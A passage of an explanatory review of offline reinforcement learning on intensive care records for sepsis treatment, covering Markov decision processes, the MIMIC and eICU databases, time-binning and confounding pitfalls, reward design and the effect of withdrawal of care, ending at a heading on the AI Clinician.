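# Offline reinforcement learning from health records: what it has achieved and how it fails

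## Treatment as a sequence of decisions, and why records are used to learn it

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a rule for sequential decisions from a fixed set of past decisions and outcomes, with no new trials. In medicine, these are the treatments clinicians gave and what then happened to their patients, which hospitals keep in electronic health records. Researchers hope to use those records to find better ways to treat future patients without first experimenting on them. They have applied the method to mechanical ventilation, insulin and diuretics, but most of the work concerns sepsis in intensive care, especially the dosing of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

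### Sepsis and the choice between fluids and vasopressors

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to infection. Doctors measure the organ failure with the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. A rise of two points or more in a patient with a suspected infection counts as sepsis, and more than 10% of such patients die in hospital. In septic shock, the most severe form, the patient needs a vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above, and blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, stays above 2 mmol/L even after adequate fluid. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

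The SOFA score reflects the doctor's decisions as well as the patient's condition, which matters for anyone who wants to learn from it. A patient on more than 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute gets all four circulation points, whatever their blood pressure on the drug. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) describes a revised version that has new thresholds and includes newer forms of organ support, but most learned sepsis policies predate it.

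Sepsis is common enough that even a small improvement in care would save many lives. In *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021*, GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators (2025) estimate that there were 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths in 2021, or 31.5% of all deaths worldwide. The count is broad because it includes every death with an infectious disease as its underlying cause, and 2021 was a pandemic year.

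While antibiotics act on the infection, doctors have to keep blood flowing to the organs. Their two main tools are intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution called a crystalloid, which fills the vessels, and a vasopressor, usually norepinephrine, which tightens them. Both do harm in excess. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) gives the physiological arguments for and against starting a vasopressor early. Early norepinephrine squeezes blood out of slack veins and back towards the heart, so it can shorten the period of low blood pressure and spare the patient litres of fluid that would otherwise leak into the tissues. But if the patient still lacks fluid, tightening the vessels may improve the blood pressure reading while blood flow through the smallest vessels gets worse.

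Guidelines leave much of this open. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues the international recommendations, suggests at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kilogram in the first three hours, or about 2.1 litres for a 70 kg person, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low. It suggests giving fluid first and a vasopressor if pressure stays low, based on evidence of very low certainty. If circulation is still poor after the initial fluid, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more. Its advice is firmer, with evidence of moderate certainty, on a pressure target of 65 mm Hg and on adding vasopressin as a second vasopressor when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. It also asks clinicians to reassess the patient often. The doctor therefore has to make the treatment decision again every few hours, after the previous decision has changed the patient's condition.

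Randomised trials have not settled the matter. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) reports ARISE FLUIDS, a trial that randomised 1,000 emergency patients to restricted fluid with early vasopressors or more fluid with later vasopressors. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in 24 hours. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was rarer in the early-vasopressor group (0.6% against 5.0%).

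A null result like this has two possible explanations. Some patients may do better with fluid and others with vasopressors, so that the gains and losses cancel in the average. A rule that distinguished these patients would then be very useful. Or the choice may hardly matter within the range the trial compared, so no algorithm can gain much from it. Work on learned sepsis policies mostly assumes the first explanation.

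### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a problem of this kind as a Markov decision process. It has five parts, which da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

- The states $S$ are the conditions a patient can be in at a given time step: blood pressure, lactate, urine output, age and so on. For sepsis, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use 46 variables in each four-hour step.
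- The actions $A$ are the treatments on offer in a step. Luo and colleagues sort fluid doses into five levels and vasopressor doses into five, which makes 25 combinations.
- The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ will be in state $s'$ at the next step.
- The reward $R$ is a number that scores the result. A simple choice is 1 when the patient leaves hospital alive and 0 at all other times.
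- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$.

The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history gives no further information about what comes next. Whether this holds depends on what the analyst includes in the state. Six litres of fluid yesterday affect how a patient responds to another litre today, so the state needs a running total of fluid or something that carries the same information.

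A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that clinicians actually followed in the records is the behaviour policy. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a patient's whole course, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. To compare treatments within a single state, one needs the Q-function. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return for a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ now and whose later treatment follows policy $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

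$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

The value of a treatment is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the states that may follow and the treatments the policy would choose there. This definition breaks a long course of treatment into single steps, with the value of each depending on the next.

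Suppose a patient's blood pressure is still low after the first fluids. The doctor can give more fluid or start norepinephrine. Four hours later the patient will be stable, have fluid on the lungs, or still have low pressure. Let the reward be 1 for survival to discharge and $\gamma$ be 1, so Q is the probability of survival. Suppose also that under the unit's usual care, 90% of stable patients survive, compared with 50% of those with fluid on the lungs and 55% of those whose pressure is still low.

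| Treatment now | Stable | Fluid on the lungs | Pressure still low | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fluid | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78 |
| Norepinephrine | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.76 |

Fluid looks slightly better. Suppose the unit improves its care of patients whose pressure stays low on norepinephrine, perhaps by adding vasopressin sooner, so that 70% of them survive instead of 55%. Norepinephrine now scores 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.82 and fluid stays at 0.78, although nothing about the first decision has changed. The right dose at noon can depend on how well the unit will treat the patient at four o'clock, and a method that judges each dose separately will miss this.

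The best possible policy has its own version of the equation, in which the average over later actions becomes a maximum:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

Q-learning, the basic algorithm behind much of this work, solves this iteratively. It starts with arbitrary values for $Q$, then repeatedly computes the right-hand side from them and moves them towards the result until they stop changing. It does not need the transition probabilities, because each recorded step supplies a state, an action, a reward and the next state, which together give one sample of the right-hand side. Once the values have settled, the learned policy picks the treatment with the highest $Q$ in each state.

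### Online and offline learning

Most of the famous successes of reinforcement learning came from online learning, in which an algorithm acts, receives the result and uses it to choose its next action. An online learner must balance exploitation, repeating what has worked, with exploration, trying unfamiliar actions to learn their effects. Exploration in a video game uses only computing time, but in an intensive care unit it would mean withholding norepinephrine from some patients in shock, or giving very large doses to patients who hardly need it, to learn how those choices affect the risk of death.

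Learning by trial and error would also take too many patients. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the known worst-case rate for an online learner. The number of episodes it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $|S|\,|A|\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the states and actions and $H$ is the number of steps. A coarse description of treatment might have 100 patient states, the 25 dose combinations and 18 four-hour steps, which cover three days. If the reward in each step lies between 0 and 1, and a shortfall of 1 is acceptable in a total that can reach 18, the formula gives about 15 million patients, before constants and logarithmic factors. The true number would be far smaller, because real physiology has regularities that an algorithm could use, but even a thousandth of that figure is about 15 times the number of patients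 in ARISE FLUIDS.

Medicine permits limited exploration through randomised trials. Investigators may assign treatments by chance when informed doctors disagree about which is better, and patients or their families have a say. Peake and colleagues, for example, left 37 of their 1,000 patients out of the analysis for lack of consent. But trials are slow and compare very few strategies. According to RPH Research Foundation's *Major sepsis study published in leading medical journal*, ARISE FLUIDS needed 51 sites in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland to compare two. But choosing among 25 dose combinations at each of 18 steps gives about 10<sup>25</sup> possible sequences of treatment.

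Offline learning involves no exploration. The algorithm learns a policy only from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state. If it overestimates the value of a treatment, it cannot try the treatment and correct the estimate from the result, as an online algorithm would. It also cannot test its policy by using it, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data gathered under another. Steier describes the difference between online and offline learning in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data span the situations that a policy would meet. An online algorithm creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline algorithm's coverage depends on what clinicians happened to do.

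Sepsis records look promising at first sight because doctors disagree about treatment. The protocol for ARISE FLUIDS (*Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*) attributes variation in early treatment to the lack of solid evidence on fluid volumes and vasopressor timing. If similar patients get different treatment because they happened to see different doctors, the records contain something like a large set of accidental experiments.

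### MIMIC and eICU

Two public collections of American records supply most of the data. The first is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which comes from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The best-known work, including the 2018 sepsis policy called the AI Clinician, used MIMIC-III, which covers more than 40,000 critical care patients between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). Its successor, MIMIC-IV, runs from 2008 to 2022 and holds 94,458 intensive care stays of 65,366 people (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). MIMIC-IV contains laboratory results, charted observations, drug and fluid infusions, urine output, and dates of death up to a year after discharge.

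These are working notes from routine care, and the MIMIC-IV team deliberately left them uncleaned, so implausible values remain. To protect privacy, the team also shifted each patient's dates by a random amount. Intervals within a patient's stay are still exact, but an analyst can place the stay only within a band of three calendar years. Treatment habits drift over 15 years, so analysts can track that drift only roughly. In the intensive care tables, the staff identifier identifies who typed an entry, not who made the decision. The behaviour policy in most studies is therefore an average over a whole hospital's staff.

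The second collection, eICU, covers many hospitals over a shorter period than the first, which comes from a single hospital. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes its source, a telehealth programme that Philips runs to support intensive care units across the United States. A catalogue entry for the data, *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, lists 200,859 unit stays of 139,367 patients at 208 centres in 2014 and 2015. Researchers often learn a policy on one collection and test it on the other to see whether it still performs well on patients from other hospitals.

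### Dynamic treatment regimes and the conditions for learning from records

Statisticians were working on this problem well before researchers applied reinforcement learning to hospital care. They call a rule that adapts treatment to a patient's changing condition a dynamic treatment regime, and Luo and colleagues still use that term for the sepsis problem.

The epidemiologist James Robins identified the central difficulty in 1986, in a paper on workers with long exposure to an industrial hazard. In sepsis, blood pressure at hour four is partly a result of the fluid given at hour zero, and it is also a reason for the dose given at hour four. Analysts who ignore this blood pressure end up comparing sicker patients with healthier ones, but adjusting for it in an ordinary regression removes part of the benefit of the first dose, because that dose worked by raising the pressure. Robins's solution,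 the g-formula, works forward one step at a time. It estimates how the patient's condition responds to each treatment, then averages the outcomes that would follow if everyone were treated under the chosen rule.

In *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2003), the statistician Susan Murphy proposed a method for finding the best rule. It models the regret of each decision, which is the outcome lost by taking that decision instead of the best one, assuming every later decision is the best available. In the notation above, this is $\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s,a') - Q^{*}(s,a)$. If the best later care gives the invented patient a 70% chance of survival when pressure stays low, and the other survival figures are unchanged, giving more fluid has a regret of 0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04, or four more deaths per hundred such patients.

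This older line of work also set out the conditions needed to estimate a policy's effect from records. The Bellman equation does not include these conditions. An algorithm will produce a Q-function from any table of states, actions and rewards, but its values describe what treatment causes only if three conditions hold at every step.

The first is that the treatment is well defined, which statisticians call consistency. The action in the data must correspond to something a doctor could carry out, and variations within it must not affect the outcome. "Early vasopressor", for example, does not specify a single treatment. Hamadtalla and colleagues found studies that set the limit for "early" anywhere from 25 minutes to three hours and measured the time from different events.

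Next comes the absence of unmeasured confounding: the record must hold every important cause that treatment and outcome share. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues show what is at stake in two formulas. Let $u$ be something the doctor noticed and the record lacks. The average reward among patients who received treatment $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_{u} E[R \mid s,a,u]\, P(u \mid s,a),$$

while the average reward if every patient in state $s$ received it is

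$$\sum_{u} E[R \mid s,a,u]\, P(u \mid s).$$

The two agree when $u$ is equally common among treated and untreated patients in the same state. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, for instance, lists mottled skin among the signs of unstable shock that may justify starting a vasopressor immediately, so a state used to learn when to start the drug needs to include skin appearance or measurements that stand in for it.

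The last condition is support, which statisticians call positivity. If the target policy, the one being evaluated, might choose a treatment in some state, clinicians must sometimes have chosen that treatment for patients in the same state. Formally, wherever $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$, the behaviour policy must also give $a$ a probability above zero. If every patient with a mean arterial pressure of 45 mm Hg in a set of records received either fluid or a vasopressor, the records cannot show what happens to such patients when they receive neither.

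## Turning a hospital record into states, actions and rewards

A hospital record is a list of timed entries, such as a blood pressure at 08:20, a lactate result at 08:40 and a bag of fluid at 09:00. It contains no states, actions or rewards. Before an algorithm can learn from it, an analyst has to decide which patients to include, how to divide their time into steps, what to put in each state, how to group the doses and what counts as a good result. The three conditions for learning from records (a well-defined treatment, no unmeasured confounding, and support) all depend on how the analyst defines the states and actions, so a bad choice can violate any of them.

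Most sepsis studies process patient records in nearly the same way. An early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), uses 17,898 patients in MIMIC-III who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. It divides each stay into four-hour windows and takes the mean or sum of each measurement within a window, which gives 48 numbers per patient per step. The action is the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the window. Each is recorded as either no dose or one of the four quartiles of the doses doctors gave, which makes five levels per drug. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) uses the same scheme as its running example, and explains that practitioners condense a patient's history into a short list of summary variables because full histories are unwieldy.

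### Choosing the patients

Different teams get different cohorts from the same database. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, also applied the Sepsis-3 criteria to MIMIC-III and got 18,377 intensive care stays. They used each patient's records from up to 28 hours before sepsis began to up to 52 hours after. A doctor treating someone 20 hours before onset does not know that sepsis is coming. The early rows therefore describe decisions made for other reasons, in patients whom the analyst selected because they later developed sepsis.

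Requiring a minimum length of stay also selects patients by what happens to them later. Sun and Tang kept only stays of at least eight hours so that they could compare step lengths on the same patients, and they warn that this may bias the sample. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, set a much higher minimum, keeping 13,943 patients with at least ten four-hour steps, or 40 hours. Their cohort excludes both a patient who dies at hour 12 and one who recovers and leaves intensive care at hour 30. If a treatment killed some patients quickly, it would look safer than it is, because those patients would never enter the data. This matters less for Wei and colleagues, who were testing a statistical method, but the same filter would be dangerous in a study meant to guide treatment.

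### One patient in two four-hour steps

Consider an invented patient whose record for one day contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:20 | Mean arterial pressure 62 mm Hg |
| 08:40 | Lactate 3.8 mmol/L |
| 09:00 | 500 mL of crystalloid |
| 10:30 | Mean arterial pressure 54 mm Hg |
| 10:40 | Norepinephrine started at 0.10 micrograms/kg/min |
| 11:30 | Mean arterial pressure 70 mm Hg |
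| 12:40 | Mean arterial pressure 66 mm Hg |
| 13:30 | Mean arterial pressure 58 mm Hg |
| 13:40 | Norepinephrine raised to 0.22 micrograms/kg/min |
| 14:00 | Lactate 2.9 mmol/L |
| 14:30 | 250 mL of crystalloid |
| 15:30 | Mean arterial pressure 71 mm Hg |

The analyst splits the day into two windows at noon, then averages the pressures, adds up the fluid and takes the highest norepinephrine dose in each. The laboratory last measured creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at 05:00, so the analyst carries that value forward into both windows. We can set the dose levels using Sun and Tang's boundaries for a four-hour step, which are 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mL of fluid and 0.08, 0.20 and 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor. Suppose the five organ systems other than circulation contribute five SOFA points throughout. Norepinephrine at 0.10 adds three circulation points, and any higher dose adds four.

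| Window | Mean pressure | Lactate | Creatinine | Fluid | Norepinephrine | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 62 | 3.8 | 1.5 (from 05:00) | 500 mL, level 2 | 0.10, level 2 | 8 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 65 | 2.9 | 1.5 (from 05:00) | 250 mL, level 1 | 0.22, level 3 | 9 |

Twelve entries have become two rows. The pressures of 54 and 58, which led the doctor to start the drug and then more than double the dose, no longer appear because they have been averaged with other readings. The second average even meets the guideline target of 65. If the patient's kidneys have been failing since breakfast, neither row shows it. If nobody had ordered the second lactate test, the later row would repeat the value of 3.8, and treatment would seem to have had no effect.

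### Which dose belongs to which state

The algorithm needs each state paired with an action and a next state. There are two common ways to make that pair from windows, and they give different results for this patient:

| Pairing | State | Action | Next state | Fall in SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose from the same window | Pressure 62, lactate 3.8 | 500 mL, norepinephrine 0.10 | Pressure 65, lactate 2.9 | −1 |
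| Dose from the following window | Pressure 62, lactate 3.8 | 250 mL, norepinephrine 0.22 | Pressure 65, lactate 2.9 | −1 |

The state and the outcome are identical in both rows, but the rows credit the outcome to different treatments.

Pairing a state with the dose from the same time window lets the policy learn from measurements taken after the dose. The average of 62 includes the reading of 70, which the nurse took 50 minutes after the norepinephrine started. Without that reading the average would be 58. The state is supposed to describe the patient before the drug, but it includes part of the drug's effect, which makes the patient look healthier at the time of the decision and the drug less effective. At the bedside the later reading would not be available when the policy chose a dose, so the states would differ from the ones it was trained on.

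The usual remedy is to take the state from the window before the dose, as Sun and Tang do. That removes the look-ahead but causes a different error. In the invented record, the pressure of 58 at 13:30 was the reason for the higher dose at 13:40. Under this pairing it belongs to the next state, so the algorithm treats it as a result of the dose. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports how often this happens to patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. When a glucose measurement and the change in insulin rate that followed it fell in the same window, binning reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases. The proportion was already high with one-hour windows and rose with wider ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of very low or very high glucose. None of these studies reports the same count for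 vasopressors, but nurses adjust vasopressors within minutes of a pressure reading, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller.

Frost and colleagues then tested how binning affects a learned policy. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that regulators accept in place of animal studies, with 30 virtual patients. A trained agent acted as a competent clinician, making decisions at irregular intervals. The team used the agent's records to train three offline algorithms, one that imitates the clinician and two forms of Q-learning designed to outperform it. They trained each algorithm separately on the original records, a version with a decision every ten minutes, and versions with two-hour and four-hour windows. They then tested the resulting policies on the virtual patients.

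Both forms of Q-learning clearly beat the simulated clinician when they learned from the original record. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original record. With ten-minute windows, only one algorithm beat the clinician, and the gain was modest. Frost and colleagues suspect that splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives a policy twelve chances to make a mistake.

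Fitted Q-evaluation, the usual check, did not reveal the damage. It is an off-policy estimate that fits a Q-function to the records by repeated regression. On the windowed data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The estimate and the policies were based on the same distorted rows. This is the study's most worrying result, because a research team with only hospital records would have seen the predicted returns but not the actual ones.

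The effect could be smaller or larger in real sepsis data than in the simulation. The simulator has fewer measurements than an intensive care record, so each one lost matters more. But the simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so time windows applied to real data also discard the information in that timing. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 had resampled their data.

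There is an established alternative. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, keep the real intervals between decisions instead of forcing them into equal steps. If $\tau$ is the time until the next decision, the Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = E\left[\, r + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward collected in the meantime. A decision that stands for six hours then discounts the future by six hours, and one that stands for ten minutes by ten minutes. For the invented patient, the doctor's change at 13:40 would become a step of its own, with the pressure of 58 in the state and the pressure of 71 in the outcome. Frost and colleagues used this form in all their training. Only one of the 50 studies they reviewed had modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

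### Whether four hours is too long

Sun and Tang trace the four-hour step to the AI Clinician, which popularised it. Of the 13 sepsis studies they list, ten used only four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps and one tried both. They credit Schulam and Saria (2018) with showing, in theoretical work, that fixed steps can bias both the learned policy and its estimated value. Sun and Tang trained policies on the same patients with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, then tested each policy on data divided into steps of each length. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, for example, they assumed that its chosen dose level applied to each of the four hours.

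The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's estimated value is a survival percentage. For the doctors, it was 94.1%. The estimates below come from weighted importance sampling, which reweights the recorded patients by how likely the policy was to treat them as their doctors did. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would provide the same information.

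| Step used in training | Survival, tested on one-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Survival, tested on four-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

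Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall, but the evidence for this is weak. All the intervals in each column overlap, and on four-hour data the first three policies are practically indistinguishable. These policies came from a version of the algorithm with a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour. The ranking changed in a second version, which learned that model with a neural network during training.

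Shorter steps describe the patient better, but the table also shows that they make a policy harder to evaluate. Although the test set held about 2,750 stays, the estimates with one-hour steps rest on the equivalent of about 50 patients or fewer. Each additional step is another chance for the doctor's action to differ from the policy's, so fewer recorded stays resemble those the policy would have produced.

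Sun and Tang trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, whatever the step length. Survival 80 hours away is therefore worth 90 points with eight-hour steps, 82 with four-hour steps and 45 with one-hour steps. This also complicates the comparison, because the policies differed in how much weight training gave to distant outcomes as well as in step length.

### States that leave something out

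A state can also be too coarse in what it measures. Suppose an analyst's state groups 100 mildly ill patients with 100 severely ill ones. Mildly ill patients survive 90% of the time with or without a vasopressor. Severely ill patients survive 60% of the time with it and 40% without it. Doctors can tell the groups apart, and give the drug to 10% of the mildly ill patients and 90% of the severely ill ones.

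| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 10 | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| Severely ill | 90 | 54 | 10 | 4 |
| Both, as the algorithm sees them | 100 | 63 | 100 | 85 |

Treating everyone would give 75% survival and treating no one 65%, but in the merged state the drug seems to lower survival from 85% to 63%. An algorithm working from the bottom row would learn to withhold a drug that saves lives. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports this kind of error in practice. When its states mixed unlike patients, the learned policies leaned towards doing nothing. The remedy was to give more weight to the measurements most strongly correlated with outcomes and treatments before grouping patients, so that patients in each group were more alike on those measurements.

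More data does not solve the problem. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give an exact condition for a single decision. Let $\mu(a \mid h)$ be the probability that doctors chose treatment $a$ for a patient with full history $h$, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ the probability under the policy being evaluated. Merging histories is harmless when the ratio

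$$w(h,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h)}$$

is the same for all the merged histories, for every treatment that the policy might choose. If it is not, the merged data are compatible with more than one value for the policy, however many patients there are. For a policy that treats everyone in the example, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 for the mildly ill and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for the severely ill, so the merged table cannot determine the policy's value. The loss is avoidable here because the record contains the severity and the analyst threw it away.

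Many teams now use a neural network to build the state. Sun and Tang trained one to compress everything recorded so far into 128 numbers, then use those numbers to reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones. This retains the patient's history, including fluid given earlier, which a single time window would omit. But the network learns to keep what helps it predict measurements, while Lee and colleagues' condition requires the state to keep whatever changed the doctors' choice of treatment. A rare sign that alters treatment may have little effect on the average prediction error, so the network may not keep it.

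### Doses on paper and doses in the patient

Sorting doses into levels makes the problem manageable, but a level doesn't specify a dose that a nurse can give. Under Sun and Tang's boundaries, fluid level 2 covers 500 mL to just under 1,000 mL in a four-hour window, and level 4 has no upper limit. A patient who received 0.22 micrograms of norepinephrine for five minutes gets the same level as one who received it for the whole window, because only the highest dose counts. If the amounts within a level have different effects, the treatment is not well defined, and the level's estimated value is an average over the mix of amounts the doctors used. Quartiles also depend on the doses one set of doctors preferred, so the third quartile in Boston may be a different dose from the third quartile elsewhere.

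Sometimes the record is wrong about the dose. A nurse may chart a drug late, or a doctor may order an infusion that never reaches the patient. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, treat the true action as hidden and the recorded one as an imperfect sign of it. In simulations with two possible actions, they recorded the wrong one 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. All five standard estimators they tried assumed the recorded action was correct, and they gave biased estimates of a policy's value. In two of the three simulated settings, the bias grew with the error rate.

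Their correction also uses the patient's next state to infer which action was taken. If the record shows that a patient received no fluid, but the next measurements look like those of someone who did, the method assigns some probability to the record being wrong. It alternates between estimating the probability of each possible true action and refitting its models of rewards and transitions with those probabilities as weights. In the simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 91% and 98% of the time.

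Bian and colleagues also applied it to 500 stays in MIMIC-III. The action was giving or withholding intravenous fluid, and the outcome was the discounted total of future SOFA scores, so lower is better. A standard estimate gave similar values for three policies: 66.3 for always giving fluid, 66.9 for giving it when SOFA was at least 3, and 67.2 for never giving it. The corrected values were 62.1, 65.9 and 68.6. With their discount factor of 0.9, the weights sum to ten, so the corrected gap between always and never giving fluid is about 0.65 SOFA points on average.

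The analysis shows that plausible charting errors could change which policy looks best, but it does not establish that patients should always receive fluid. MIMIC-III has no independent log of what patients received, so nobody can check whether the correction is right. The method also assumes that, given the state and the true action, charting errors are unrelated to what happens next. That may fail when a patient collapses, the nurse is too busy to chart on time, and the state does not show the collapse.

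### Choosing the reward

Survival is the outcome that patients care about most, and a reward for survival alone avoids arguments about which measurements matter. But it gives the algorithm little to learn from, because a patient with 20 four-hour steps contributes 20 decisions and only one result, and the algorithm must work out which decisions contributed to it. The analyst also has to choose when to measure survival. Sun and Tang gave the reward to patients who were alive at discharge or at the end of the recorded sequence, which runs no later than 52 hours after onset. A patient who died on day six could therefore count as a survivor. This may be one reason only 5.9% of their cohort died, when the Sepsis-3 definition describes patients whose risk of dying in hospital is above 10%.

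Intermediate rewards give feedback at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* pays for improvements in clinical measures along the way, and Wei and colleagues use the fall in SOFA from one step to the next:

$$R_t = -(\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1} - \mathrm{SOFA}_t).$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the first score minus the last, so the total depends partly on how ill the patient was at the start.

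A reward based on SOFA can also penalise treatment directly. Between the invented patient's two windows, her average pressure rose and her lactate fell, but the reward was −1. Her SOFA score had gone from 8 to 9 only because the doctor raised the norepinephrine above 0.10. A policy could increase its reward by giving less of the drug, at least until the patient's other organs began to deteriorate. A reward based on lactate avoids this problem, but lactate is available only when somebody orders the test.

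Doctors order tests because they are worried, so the missing results differ from the ones in the record. Carrying the last value forward turns an unmeasured change into a reward of zero. To study rewards whose chance of being missing depends on their size, Wei and colleagues took sepsis data with every reward present and deleted between 20% and 80% of the rewards in this way. Estimates from standard methods moved further from the full-data estimate as more rewards were deleted, while those from a method that inferred the missing rewards from the patient's next state stayed close to it. Because the deletions were artificial, the experiment shows that such a bias can be corrected when its form is known, but not how large it is in real records.

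The choice between a distant and an immediate goal also changes the policy. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* compared a reward for survival with a reward for correcting the immediate disturbance in blood pressure and circulation. The short-term reward produced policies closer to what doctors did. Current guidelines have a similar short-term goal, as the study notes, so this agreement is easy to explain. It does not show that the short-term policy saves more lives. A survival policy that disagrees with doctors is not necessarily better either, since a long-term reward is more exposed to errors in the earlier steps.

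### Deaths after treatment was withdrawn

Some intensive care patients die after their doctors withdraw treatment. When further treatment can no longer help, doctors and the family may agree on comfort care, and the team turns off the vasopressor. Suppose the invented patient gets worse over the next three days, her norepinephrine dose reaches 0.50 micrograms, and her family agrees to comfort care. The next row of her data shows a very high lactate, a vasopressor dose of zero and then death. Unless the state includes the decision to withdraw treatment, this row looks like an ordinary dosing choice.

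The effect depends on the algorithm. One that imitates doctors will learn that the right dose for a patient with very high lactate is often low or zero, and so will undertreat the sickest patients. Because stopping the drug was almost always followed by death, an algorithm that learns from outcomes will overestimate the benefit of continuing it and overtreat the same patients.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for the first error in models trained on MIMIC-III. They artificially changed a patient's measurements and checked whether the model's response agreed with the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. One model, the Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although a deteriorating patient in shock would normally receive a higher dose. A second model responded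 in the expected direction. It restricted its actions, reweighted the data by how likely each treatment was, and used conservative learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions with little support in the data. Ren and Liao argue that the usual measures, prediction error and fitted Q-evaluation, cannot detect this failure. A model that copies withdrawal predicts the doctors' actions well, because the doctors did withdraw treatment.

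A policy that copied the withdrawal of treatment would show a reversed response to lactate, but other faults could also cause this, including the merged states and misplaced doses described above. Analysts can address withdrawal more directly by finding the comfort-care decision in the record and ending the patient's sequence there. They must then decide whether to count the patient's later death in the reward. Counting it penalizes the last active treatment, which may have been reasonable, while dropping these patients removes many of the people for whom treatment failed.

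## The AI Clinician: a sepsis policy learned from records

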